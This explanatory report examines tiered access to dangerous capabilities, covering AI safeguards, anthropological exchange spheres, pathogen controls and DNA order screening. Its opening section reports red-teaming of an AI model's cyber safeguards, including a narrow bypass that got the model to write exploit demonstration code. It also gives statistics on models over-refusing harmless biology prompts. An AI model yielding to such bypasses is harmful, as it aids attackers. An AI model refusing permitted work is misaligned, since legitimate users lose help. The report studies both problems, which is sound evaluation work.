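Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, is a demanding test of tiered access because anyone with an ordinary account can try to bypass its safeguards. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards. Anthropic's staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several private organisations then spent thousands of hours in total trying to break them. Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities. It also said perfect resistance was probably impossible for any developer and someone would probably find a universal bypass eventually.

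Testers spent thousands of hours without finding a universal bypass, which suggests that finding one takes a lot of work. But the public has much more time than they do. Anthropic put the number of people with access to Fable 5 in the hundreds of millions. If there were 200 million, and one in 100,000 spent an hour trying to break the safeguards, that would add 2,000 hours. The test results also come from Anthropic's own summary, including those from tests in which AISI took part.

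A narrow bypass became known within days of launch. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. This led to the government's June order. Anthropic then tested other models and found that less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

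Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That figure applies only to this technique, not to all bypasses. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic considers the Amazon bypass minor, and has drafted a scale with its Glasswing partners for rating the severity of bypasses. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and is based on how much ability an attacker gains, how many tasks the bypass works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily someone can find it. If the attacker gains nothing over existing tools, the score is 0 regardless of the other factors. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A bypass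 that let a model discover the flaw then would have been serious, but it would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

This is a sensible way to decide what to repair first. But a low score then partly reflects what other models can do, so it is weaker evidence of whether the safeguards worked. Developers also have an interest in scoring their own failures low, which is a reason to have someone else apply the scale.

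### The cost of a safety margin

Anthropic sets Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A bypass that gets slightly past the classifier may then reach only low-risk work. But the margin also stops legitimate users. Anthropic intends to allow debugging, secure coding and the repair of known flaws, but accepts that the classifier will sometimes block them. The classifier it added after the Amazon report flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic reported how often it blocks the bypass, but not how often it blocks legitimate work.

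That missing number matters because most requests are legitimate. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 security requests are malicious, and a filter catches 99 of them but wrongly blocks 2% of the legitimate ones. It would block about 2,000 legitimate requests, or about 20 for every malicious one. (These rates are made up, and nobody outside the companies knows the real ones.) Tiered access reduces these mistakes for vetted users but not for everyone else.

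### Measuring errors in both directions

Better numbers exist for biology. BioTIER is a benchmark from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, that tests both whether a model refuses dangerous questions and whether it answers harmless ones. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts by hand, and all of them went through three rounds of review. The prompts fall into three groups:

- 249 concern the most dangerous knowledge, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens. Models should refuse them for practically everyone.
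- 149 concern dual-use research, such as detailed methods for engineering viruses. Models should refuse them for the public and answer them for verified researchers.
- 144 are harmless, though many deal with subjects close to the dangerous ones. Models should answer them for anyone.

Marshall and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on 52 models from ten developers, assuming the user was a member of the public. The models refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the dangerous and dual-use prompts. Most models answered over 98% of the harmless prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 78.7%. The models that refused dangerous and dual-use prompts most reliably generally also refused too many harmless ones. Their mistakes were concentrated in borderline subjects, so a biologist with an everyday question would probably be refused less often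 than these figures suggest.

Counting refusals alone can therefore make a model look better than it is. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested 19 models on biological research prompts, also uses Youden's J, which measures how well a model separates risky requests from harmless ones. In its usual form, this is the share of dangerous requests refused plus the share of harmless requests answered, minus one. A perfect model scores 1, and one that refuses everything scores 0. When the formula is applied to the BioTIER results, Sonnet 4.6 scores 0.73, while Claude Opus 4.8, which refused slightly less but answered more of the harmless prompts, scores above 0.8. The index weights both errors equally, but someone worried about a pandemic may reasonably accept wrongly refusing many students to prevent one dangerous answer.

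Safeguards on a hosted model can also change without the user knowing. Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July, only weeks after the first round, using the same prompts and grading.

| Model | Dangerous and dual-use prompts refused, first test | Same prompts refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
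| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

The share of harmless prompts that each model answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. Google's improvement coincided with a change in where Gemini's refusals came from. In July nearly all of them came from the interface around the model, whereas previously none had. The change took only weeks and had little effect on legitimate users. But the safeguards on GPT-5.5 and Grok weakened over the same period, and a customer or regulator who relied on the first test would not have known this.

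Nearly all the models share some gaps. One group of dangerous prompts, whose subject the researchers keep secret, accounted for over 40% of the mistaken answers from each of the four models that refused most reliably. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in that group. Someone refused by one service can also try another. Together, the four models tested in July answered about 60% of the 398 dangerous and dual-use prompts, although Opus 4.8 contributed nothing to that total. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, answered 379 by itself.

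BioTIER asks direct questions, one at a time, and doesn't test attempts to bypass safeguards. It also doesn't check whether an answer is correct or would help anyone cause harm. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) more closely simulates an attacker who hides the purpose of a request. It gives AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, 61 routine research tasks and 46 that conceal a hazard. The agents missed many of the hidden hazards and refused a significant share of the routine work. When they could reason about the biology in a request, they sometimes caught a threat that simpler filters had missed, which suggests that better safeguards could reduce both kinds of error.

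*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, says that the Beam model refused 62.9% of BioTIER's most dangerous prompts and 67.3% of its dual-use prompts, while answering 97.2% of the harmless ones. Similar refusal rates for the first two groups are reasonable for the general public, since the model should refuse both. Under tiered access, however, the model should answer a verified virologist's dual-use prompts while still refusing the most dangerous ones, and BioTIER's published results don't cover any model's behaviour for such a user. Testing this would require sending the 149 dual-use prompts from both an ordinary account and a verified one, then checking that the verified account still couldn't get answers to the 249 most dangerous ones.

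## How have societies kept goods and knowledge inside restricted circles?

Societies restricted who could obtain things long before user accounts and identity checks existed. Economic anthropologists have found many places where people sort goods into classes, called exchange spheres. They trade goods freely within a sphere but don't trade them for goods from another sphere, or are looked down on if they do.

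The standard example comes from the Tiv, a farming people in Nigeria among whom Paul and Laura Bohannan did fieldwork around 1950. Paul Bohannan described the Tiv's spheres of exchange in "Some Principles of Exchange and Investment among the Tiv" (1955), and four years later he tried to explain how colonial money had affected those spheres. Later researchers have disputed much of his account, and their objections help explain what such barriers need to last.

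### Three spheres among the Tiv

Bohannan's model describes the Tiv economy before British rule, which began around 1900. The table follows Röschenthaler's summary in *Tauschsphären* (2010) and lists the spheres from lowest to highest.

| Sphere | Main goods | How people exchanged them |
|---|---|---|
| Subsistence | Yams, vegetables, chickens, goats, pots, hoes | By haggling in the marketplace; most sellers were women |
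| Prestige | Cattle, horses, slaves, white cloth, brass rods, medicines, magical objects, ritual offices | Mostly outside the marketplace, through senior men and long-distance traders |
| Rights in people | Rights over women and their children | By swapping daughters between family heads |

In Bohannan's account, brass rods and white cloth served as money only within the prestige sphere. Everyone in the marketplace haggled and hoped to make a profit, but prestige goods didn't belong there. When Igbo traders once brought two horses to a market, people found it so odd that nobody bought them.

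Bohannan called an exchange within one sphere, such as a pot for yams, a conveyance. Conveyances were morally neutral. An exchange between spheres was a conversion, and other people judged it. A man gained prestige by turning food into cloth or cattle and then using those to marry, and he lost prestige by converting in the other direction. He would sell a cow to buy food only in an emergency, after asking his relatives for help.

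Upward conversion earned respect partly because it was difficult, since food is bulky, cheap and perishable. Keith Hart, an economic anthropologist whose critique appears in Savage Minds' *Anthro Classics Online* (2010), illustrates the difficulty by asking how many peas it would take to buy a slave.

It also brought a lasting gain. In an ordinary Tiv marriage, family heads swapped daughters within a pool of related kin groups. But a man could also marry a woman from another people, often to the south, by giving her family goods known as bridewealth. The pool had no claim on the children of such a marriage, so he had exchanged things that rot or die for descendants and followers of his own.

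### What colonial rule changed

Bohannan blamed the breakdown of this system mainly on general-purpose money, which can pay for anything and gives everything a price on the same scale. Once coins circulated, a person could sell yams in small amounts, save the proceeds, buy prestige goods such as cattle, and enter the marriage market without the elders' help.

But the British changed several other things over the same period. They abolished slavery, which removed one of the main prestige goods, and the supply of brass rods dried up. They demanded taxes, so men needed cash. Igbo traders could now travel freely, and they bought food from Tiv women to sell elsewhere, which raised local prices. In 1927, under pressure from missionaries, the colonial government banned marriage by exchange, the normal transaction in the top sphere, and allowed only marriage with bridewealth.

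Because so much changed at once, it is hard to say how much of the effect came from money alone. Maurice Bloch and Jonathan Parry, who edited *Money and the Morality of Exchange* (1989), give more weight to young men's new access to wages. They also point out that Tiv land was still not for sale in the 1950s, although it was becoming scarce and money had been around for decades.

The marriage ban didn't work as intended either. Akiga, who wrote a history of his people, the Tiv, reported that families got around it by splitting an exchange into two marriages that looked separate. One family gave gifts and received a bride. Then the bride's father brought gifts to the groom's family and tried to obtain a bride in return. According to Röschenthaler, the Tiv had thus made money part of exchange marriage, which simply became more expensive.

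Money also reached the Lele, in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo. Young men could earn wages, but their elders could not. The elders insisted on goods as bridewealth because they would have lost control over marriage if they had accepted cash. Mary Douglas and Baron Isherwood conclude that the elders kept money from gaining the influence it had elsewhere. A common currency makes it easier to enter a restricted circle, but only if someone inside accepts it.

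### An entrepreneur in Darfur

Fredrik Barth's "Economic Spheres in Darfur" (1967) describes a man who made money from such a barrier. The Fur, farmers in western Sudan, grew millet and sold some crops for cash. Gunnar Haaland's photographs from 1965, published by the University of Bergen, show villagers selling millet and dried tomatoes to Arab traders. But the Fur thought it shameful to work for wages or sell beer. Instead, someone who needed help in the fields brewed beer and held a work party. Guests, some uninvited, came to drink, sing and work, and the host later worked at other people's parties.

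Labour and beer therefore formed one sphere, and goods with a cash price formed another. An Arab merchant connected them. He bought millet where it was cheap, had his wife brew beer from it, and gave the beer to villagers in return for work on a plot where he grew tomatoes to sell. In Barth's account, about £5 worth of millet brought in more than £100.

That is a return of twenty to one, not counting transport and the wife's labour. The gap could be so large because nobody in the village sold labour, so there was no wage to compare with the price of tomatoes. The workers considered the beer a fair return for a day's work because they judged it by the standards of a party.

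The village disapproved of exchanging labour for money, but the merchant did so through three steps it accepted: buying grain for cash, brewing beer for helpers and selling vegetables. A rule against a direct exchange works only if no chain of permitted exchanges has the same result, and the more profitable the forbidden exchange is, the harder people will look for such a chain. Such barriers can still last a long time if few people can see both sides of them. The merchant was an outsider who knew prices elsewhere and had less reason to care what the village thought of him.

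### How much of Bohannan's account survives?

*The Impact of Money on an African Subsistence Economy* (Bohannan, 1959) begins by dismissing most claims that Africans had money before European trade, saying they "tend to evaporate or to emerge as tricks of definition". This matters for Bohannan's theory, which holds that the barriers depended on the lack of a currency that could cross them.

Latham's *Currency, Credit and Capitalism on the Cross River in the pre-colonial era* (1971) starts from a version of the theory that Mary Douglas had made popular. She thought the Tiv rods worked as a rationing system, because a rod was too valuable for everyday purchases and couldn't be divided, so ordinary people couldn't save up rods to buy prestige goods. But traders on the Cross River, south of the Tiv, split rods into thin wires. D. C. Dorward's 1976 study of Tiv trade raised the same problem for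 both Tiv currencies. People could sew strips of cloth together to pay for prestige goods or take them apart for the market, and they could use brass in different sizes. Röschenthaler concludes that cloth and brass circulated in all three spheres.

The scale of trade is also evidence against Bohannan. He and George Dalton had written that transactions in markets like those of the Tiv were tiny. Guyer (1992), in *"Peripheral Markets" and the purchase of museum collections*, collects figures that suggest much larger trade. Five German and French companies shipped about 14 billion cowrie shells, which served as money, to Africa between 1851 and 1869. One museum in Belgium holds at least 120 shapes and sizes of metal currency from Equatorial Africa alone. These figures aren't specific to the Tiv, so they can't show how an ordinary Tiv household paid for things. But they make it unlikely that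 the Tiv, who lived between two major trading regions, first learned about money from the British.

Guyer's *Marginal Gains* (2004) follows the exchanges beyond Tiv country. A man could sell crops and chickens for cloth, sell the cloth to Hausa traders from the north for brass, and use the brass to buy guns or cattle. Each step looks like an exchange within one sphere, or nearly so, but together they turn food into prestige goods. Guyer proposes seeing the spheres as "institutions that facilitated asymmetrical exchanges across value registers" rather than as barriers. On this view, a man who refused to spend his brass on yams may have been saving it for a better deal further along the trade route. This view also gives no particular reason to expect three spheres.

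Some critics even denied that spheres exist, and argued that upward conversion is just profit-seeking. But profit-seeking alone can't explain why selling a cow for food was embarrassing as well as expensive. Guyer doesn't question Bohannan's observations, and in her 1992 paper she argues for reworking the idea rather than dropping it.

Researchers also disagree about whom the barriers served, which Bohannan did not address. Sillitoe (2006) argues in *Why Spheres of Exchange?* that in societies without chiefs or a state, separating the production of food from the production of wealth prevents anyone from controlling what others need to live. An ambitious man can't use the shells or feathers he collects to control the food supply. Neo-Marxist anthropologists, and Douglas and Isherwood, instead see the barriers as protecting elders' privilege, because controlling marriage let senior men keep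 younger men working for them and women under their authority.

The two explanations may each be true of different places. Sillitoe himself thinks the Tiv are untypical, because goods moved so readily between their spheres. For the Tiv, the second explanation seems stronger, since the elders controlled the two upper spheres and complained loudest when money arrived. Röschenthaler raises a further problem for any theory in which the system regulates itself, because moral disapproval works only while there are people who will enforce it. Among the Ejagham of the Cross River region, she found that older women were the enforcers of last resort and could punish offenders through ritual.

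Bohannan's description of how the Tiv ranked exchanges still holds up. They distinguished trading from converting, admired conversion in one direction and despised it in the other, and kept marriage apart from the market. But the spheres were not fully separate even well before colonial rule, money was not new, and coins alone did not end the system.

### Knowledge that the giver keeps

Some of the things in the Tiv prestige sphere, such as medicines and ritual offices, consisted partly of knowledge. Unlike someone who trades away a cow, someone who teaches a ritual still has it afterwards. Tiv men sometimes acquired ritual offices from neighbouring peoples, and villages in the Cross River region bought whole ritual associations from one another. The buyers paid in food and in prestige goods or money, and the deal included a feast.

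Guyer's museum collectors encountered the same difference. In the early 1900s they travelled along the rivers of Equatorial Africa and bought nearly everything that people there made, including canoes, charms, spears and houseposts. They also photographed dances and recorded songs, but Guyer points out that they did not acquire the dances themselves, or offices and titles. Owning a recording of a song did not give a collector the standing to perform it.

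Simon Harrison's "Ritual as Intellectual Property" (1992) argues that many groups in Melanesia, the region of the Pacific that includes Papua New Guinea, treated rituals much as they treated pigs and shell valuables, as property to give, sell or fight over. The owner of a ritual had the right to stage it, like the holder of a copyright. Others might have watched it many times and known well how it went, but they were not allowed to stage it.

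This right is easier to protect than a secret because rituals are performed in front of an audience. If a village performs a dance it hasn't paid for, the owners will hear about it. Margaret Mead described the trade in dances among the Arapesh of New Guinea in the 1930s. Villages saved up pigs, tobacco, feathers and shell rings for years to buy a dance from a village nearer the coast, along with its songs, costumes and magic. Later they could sell it to villages further inland. The sellers had often grown tired of the dance by then, so they didn't much mind giving up their advantage.

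At Avatip, a village on the Sepik River in Papua New Guinea where Harrison worked, clans owned large stocks of personal names that came from their ancestors. Everyone could hear the names, but only a few senior men in each clan knew in full the secret myths behind them. When two clans claimed the same name, they held a public debate in which speakers had to show they knew the secret myths. The clans restricted the myths largely because the myths served as proof of who owned the names.

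This made the myths worth stealing, and marriage created opportunities, since a man might learn things from his mother's clan that his own clan could use. The myths were stored only in memory, so they could leak only when one person taught them to another face to face. Leaks still happened, but they spread more slowly, and the owners had few people to suspect.

People in New Ireland, also in Papua New Guinea, went further and got rid of the physical copy. Carvers made elaborate sculptures called malangan for funeral ceremonies. The hosts displayed a sculpture briefly and then let it rot, burned it or, in colonial times, sold it to a collector. For a payment, they gave others the right to make the design again. Anyone who copied it without permission had to work from memory and then show the result in public.

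### What recording did to restricted knowledge

Eric Michaels, an American anthropologist, worked in the 1980s with Warlpiri people at Yuendumu in central Australia, who were starting to make their own videos. In "Constraints on Knowledge in an Economy of Oral Information" (1985), he argued that knowledge was a form of wealth in Aboriginal society and that older people's authority rested on controlling it. Kinship, age, gender and ties to the places involved determined who could hear a story, see a design or attend a ceremony. Even someone who knew a story well might have no right to repeat it.

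Under these rules, the teller chose the occasion and could see who was listening. Young people learned in stages over many years, from relatives who judged whether they were ready. A recording removes that judgement because anyone with the tape can play it, including people of the wrong age or gender and people who have never heard of the rules.

Restrictions can also begin to apply after a recording is made. Warlpiri people, like many other Aboriginal groups, avoid the names and images of the recently dead. When knowledge is only spoken, a community can start avoiding them at once. With tapes, somebody has to find every copy that shows the dead person and put it away, which is possible only if there are few copies and their holders cooperate.

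Such a recording can stay private for decades before it is published. In 1940, Pitjantjatjara men told Charles Mountford, an Australian ethnographer, about secret matters of men's religion. He published some of it in 1976 in *Nomads of the Australian Desert*. That year, Pitjantjatjara men asked the Supreme Court of the Northern Territory to stop the book, because women, children and uninitiated men might see it. The court accepted that Mountford had received the information in confidence and barred sales in the territory. The order kept the book out of local shops, but it didn't apply outside the territory and couldn't make anyone who had read the book forget what was in it.

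Michaels described how Francis Jupurrurla Kelly, a Warlpiri video maker, fitted his work to the existing rules on restricted knowledge. When Kelly filmed an old man's account of a massacre that police had carried out in 1928, a large party of relatives came along but never appeared on screen. They had to be there because they shared responsibility for the story and could vouch for the way he told it. The community also kept its own tapes. The difficulty began when a tape went to people outside these relationships.

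The Mukurtu archive is an attempt to build such rules into software. It began in Tennant Creek, in the Northern Territory, where Warumungu people worked with Kimberly Christen, an American anthropologist, on photographs and recordings that missionaries, researchers and museums had made of them. Mukurtu is the Warumungu word for a woven bag in which elders kept sacred objects. In the first version, each user had a profile listing family, gender and place in the community, and the software showed only the items that a person with that profile was allowed to see. For example, it could hide records of women's ceremonies from men, or hide pictures of someone who had died. Mukurtu has since become free software, which Indigenous communities elsewhere use with their own rules, called cultural protocols.

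This solves part of the problem with tapes. After a death, the community can change one setting to hide the picture from everyone who uses the archive. In a small town, it's also hard to lie about one's family to the people who run the computer. But the software controls only what it displays. If users take home a printed photograph or a copied file, whether they follow the rules depends on them and the people around them, as it did before. The missionaries and museums may also still have the originals, which the archive doesn't control.

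### What made restrictions hold

The condition that Bohannan emphasised, the lack of a common measure of value, now seems the least important. It helps to maintain a barrier, because people who can't compare labour with tomatoes won't notice that they are trading one for too little of the other. But the Lele elders kept their barrier after money arrived, and many institutions in rich countries keep theirs. In the critique that Savage Minds reprinted, Hart remarks that a street trader won't get his son into Eton no matter how many oranges he sells, though he adds that money has long found its way into elites that claim it can't buy entry. Copying doesn't create a common measure of value either, since a secret myth has no obvious price whether it is in someone's memory or on a tape.

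Scarcity mattered more, and copying removes it. The Tiv got most prestige goods from outside, in limited numbers, so senior men could control access by controlling the trade. Scarcity also gave each owner a reason to be careful, because he lost whatever he gave away. Someone who copies a secret tape for a friend still has the tape. The secret may be worth less afterwards, but that loss is spread across everyone who held it, so the person who made the copy bears only a small part.

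Most of the transfers in these cases were also easy to see. A village notices when cattle arrive, a bride leaves or a cow goes missing. Someone can copy a tape in private and leave the original on the shelf, so the owners may never know. They also can't detect people watching a tape at home, but they can still detect an unauthorised performance of a dance, because performances are as public as they were before recording. The right to perform may therefore outlast the secret.

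Sanctions depend on knowing who broke the rule and having some hold over them. The Tiv man who sold a cow for food faced people whose help he would need again, and at Avatip a leak could be traced through a few relatives. A community can still shame or punish a member who passes on a copy, if it finds out who did it. But the next person to receive the copy may live far away, need nothing from the community and have promised it nothing.

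## What happened when biology restricted pathogens, papers and DNA orders?

Biologists have tried to restrict living organisms, written methods and the synthetic DNA that can turn a written sequence back into an organism. In principle, a pathogen is easier to guard than a story or a tape because a laboratory can lock it up. But microbes multiply, so someone who takes a trace of a culture can grow more of it, and the owner may not notice that any is missing.

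### Guarding the stock

In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program regulates who may possess, use or transfer dangerous pathogens and toxins. Its list includes the organisms that cause anthrax, Ebola and smallpox, as well as several diseases of livestock and crops. Until 2001, federal rules dealt mainly with shipments of them. That year's anthrax letters led Congress to regulate possession too, and the present program began in 2003.

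An institution that wants to work with a listed agent must describe the work, the rooms and the people who will have access. Inspectors visit before it receives a certificate, which it must normally renew at least every three years. Each person also needs a security risk assessment, in which the FBI searches electronic records for legal bars to access, such as a serious criminal conviction or unlawful immigration status. This approval also expires after three years. Institutions need permission before each transfer and must report any theft, loss or release immediately.

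At the end of 2024, the latest year with a full annual report, 230 institutions were registered with the Federal Select Agent Program and 8,902 people had approval. That year the program granted 4,210 new or renewed approvals and barred 18 people, seven of them because they were in the country unlawfully. It carried out 196 inspections and revoked no registrations. Laboratories reported no thefts, nine losses (agents they couldn't account for) and 273 releases, a category that includes exposing a worker. None of the releases made anyone ill. For 2025, the program has published only inspection figures. It issued 164 final reports, 88% of them within the target of 30 business days.

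Eighteen refusals are very few. Unsuitable people may not apply, or the check may be too coarse to find them, and the figures don't show which. The safety record is more informative. The program knows of no deaths among laboratory workers and no illness among the public from work in regulated laboratories since 2003. This is weaker evidence about deliberate misuse, because attacks with laboratory pathogens were already very rare.

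The program also controls only one source of most of these organisms. Anthrax, for example, still occurs in animals. In 2024, laboratories notified the program 1,484 times that they had identified a listed agent during diagnosis or testing.

### The anthrax letters and the vetted insider

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. In 2008 the FBI concluded that the sole culprit was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland. He killed himself that July, before prosecutors charged him, so the case never went to trial.

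As part of that case, investigators collected more than 1,000 samples from laboratories that held the same strain, compared them genetically with the spores in the letters, and identified a flask in Ivins's keeping as the parent material. The FBI then asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review this work. Its committee reported in 2011 that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask as the source but didn't prove it, because the same variants might have arisen independently in another culture. It also found that the Justice Department had overstated the link. The committee did not assess the rest of the FBI's evidence, such as Ivins's unusual night-time hours in the laboratory, and took no position on his guilt.

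If the FBI was right, the stock control kept outsiders out but didn't stop one of the scientists it was meant to serve. Ivins had worked with anthrax for two decades and could get it without help. A panel that later examined his psychiatric records concluded that they contained enough to disqualify him from a security clearance. He kept his laboratory access until late 2007, so he presumably also passed the FBI records check that Congress introduced after the attacks. Such a check covers a person's past and, like the identity checks for AI models, can't establish what they intend to do.

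The government responded by supervising a smaller group of agents more closely. A 2010 presidential order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, created a Tier 1 for agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. Institutions that hold Tier 1 agents must now assess people's suitability before giving them access and monitor them for warning signs afterwards, which is closer to what was needed in the Ivins case. In 2024, 119 of the 230 registered institutions held Tier 1 agents.

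The same order expressed concern that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage legitimate research. The number of registered institutions has fallen in most years since 2015, and 105 withdrew between 2015 and 2024. The three that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents, so the decline doesn't prove that the rules caused any withdrawals. A rule in the Federal Register (2024) also shortened the list in January 2025 by removing five agents, including the three *Brucella* species that had been registered most often at the laboratories overseen mainly by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

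### H5N1: a method with no restricted channel

In 2011 two groups of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. The researchers wanted to know whether it could start a pandemic. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

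The US government had funded both projects, and it asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers. In December 2011 the board, which could only advise, recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The journals were willing to consider cuts if the government found a way to get the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them, for example to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses.

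In January 2012, leading flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days to give governments time to find a solution. (The pause lasted a year.) Officials then had several difficulties designing the restricted channel.

- Many people had a good reason to see the details, including laboratories in countries where H5N1 was circulating. Nobody had agreed who would decide between applicants or how to punish a recipient who passed the papers on.
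- American policy mostly treated research as either classified or open. The government couldn't easily protect unclassified papers from freedom-of-information requests. Export rules that exempted published research could also apply to details withheld from publication, which made it harder to send them abroad.
- The viruses that the researchers started from had come from Indonesia and Vietnam. Countries that share samples expect to share in the results, and a channel run from Washington might have shut them out.

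In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 experts to Geneva, many of them flu specialists. They concluded that nobody could set up a workable channel soon, and that publishing the papers in full after a delay would be better than publishing them with parts missing.

The US board met again at the end of March. The authors had revised their papers and explained their results in more detail, including that Fouchier's altered virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. The board also heard that the findings could help surveillance, and the government had just introduced a new policy for overseeing such research. This time the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. One of the six, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained that the organisers had chosen speakers who favoured publication.

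The Dutch government still required Fouchier to obtain an export licence, which it granted in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The restriction therefore held for between four and six months after the board's request. It held because two journals were prepared to wait, and it ended partly because officials could find no arrangement between secrecy and publication. New information about the risk mattered as well, so the reversal doesn't show that the lack of a channel alone decided the matter. By the time the board first saw the papers, though, the experiments were finished, reviewers had copies, and Fouchier had described his main results at a conference. (Proposals to release biological data in tiers now try to build the channel that was missing in 2012.)

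US policy has since moved the control to an earlier stage, the funding of experiments. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) describes a July 2026 ban on federal funding for experiments that make biological agents more dangerous in specified ways and could seriously harm society. Wain-Hobson (2026), who campaigns against such research and welcomes the ban, reads it as covering work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. If a laboratory never does the experiment, it has no method to leak. But the public loses whatever the experiment would have taught, and laboratories that depend on other funders can still do the work.

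### Botulinum "type H": waiting for a treatment

In 2013 Stephen Arnon and Jason Barash of the California Department of Public Health described a botulinum toxin from a baby with botulism. They believed that it was a new type, which they called H, and that no existing antitoxin worked against it. After consulting US government agencies, they published their findings without the toxin's gene sequence, which they intended to release once a treatment existed. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* waived its rule that authors deposit sequences in a public database.

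This was much easier to enforce than the plan for H5N1, because one state laboratory had both the bacterium and the sequence, and it wanted to keep the sequence private. The restriction also had a stated reason and a condition for ending it, so it didn't depend on a promise to keep the sequence secret indefinitely.

The arrangement lasted a little over a year. By the end of 2014 government scientists had published the bacterium's genome, including the toxin gene. In 2015 CDC researchers reported that the supposed new type was a hybrid of known toxins, and that the antitoxin doctors already had for type A neutralised it.

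The secrecy worked, but the danger turned out to be much smaller than the discoverers thought. Withholding the sequence also made their claim harder to check, because other specialists couldn't compare it with those of known toxins, and some complained at the time. That decision may still have been reasonable given what was known in 2013. A small group of outside specialists with access to both the sequence and the bacterium could probably have found the mistake sooner, at little extra risk.

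### Horsepox: when a sequence replaces the stock

Smallpox is probably the most closely guarded pathogen in the world. After the WHO declared it eradicated in 1980, countries destroyed their samples or sent them to other laboratories, and today only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, may keep the virus. As far as anyone knows, nobody has stolen it from either. But in 2014 a government scientist clearing out a storage room near Washington found forgotten vials of it from the 1950s, and some still contained live virus.

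In January 2018 a team led by David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, reported building horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox that isn't known to harm people and may be extinct in nature. The team worked from a published sequence and bought the DNA from a commercial supplier, reportedly for about $100,000. Tonix, an American drug company, supported the project because it wanted to develop a safer smallpox vaccine.

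Researchers built horsepox from its published genome, without needing a sample of the virus. This matters for smallpox because scientists published its genome in the 1990s, when nobody could have built the virus from it. Publishing must have looked safe at the time, and no government can take the sequence back now. Guarding the two remaining smallpox stocks still prevents theft and accidents, but it no longer prevents everyone else from obtaining the virus.

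Researchers disagreed about how much the experiment had changed. Evans argued that it had been clear since 2002, when another team made poliovirus, that viruses could be made from synthetic DNA. Critics replied that poxviruses are much larger than poliovirus, and that a successful example makes the next attempt easier. Both sides are probably right. But Evans's laboratory had decades of experience with poxviruses, so its success is poor evidence of what a novice could do. Working with a virus also takes skill beyond knowing its sequence, and that skill is harder to copy than a file.

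### Moving the control to the DNA supplier

A sequence stored as data can't infect anyone until somebody makes the corresponding molecule, and most laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialised companies. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, calls these companies the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists. Screening DNA orders can therefore limit how people use a sequence even after it has spread.

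In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes order screening from the point of view of a DNA company's executive. The supplier compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

Suppliers need to check both the sequence and the customer. A vaccine developer and an attacker may order the same DNA, just as they may ask an AI model for the same thing, so a supplier can't use the sequence alone to decide whether to fill an order. A supplier that checked only customers would miss a dangerous order from someone with respectable credentials. Screening probably wouldn't have stopped the horsepox project, since an established university laboratory with a medical purpose is the kind of customer that suppliers approve.

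When a supplier refuses a DNA order, the buyer doesn't get the molecule, even if the sequence is online. But the supplier has this power only until delivery. Laboratories routinely copy DNA, so a supplier that discovers a month later that the buyer gave a false identity can alert the police but can't take back what it sent.

For most of its history, screening of DNA orders depended on goodwill. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* reports that leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common protocol. Gammack calls the result "largely an honor system". Screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning away a customer, who may then buy from a company that doesn't screen. In a 2023 test arranged with the FBI's knowledge, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute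 of Technology (MIT) ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The fragments were harmless on their own, but the test suggests the checks were easy to get past.

### The rules in 2026

US government guidance was also voluntary at first. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces it from 2010 to a 2023 executive order that made screening a condition of federal research funding. A new administration ordered a replacement in May 2025 and missed its own deadline by 15 months. On 2 October 2026, Ram pointed out that suppliers had 11 days to meet a stricter screening standard but still lacked the promised guidance on how to meet it.

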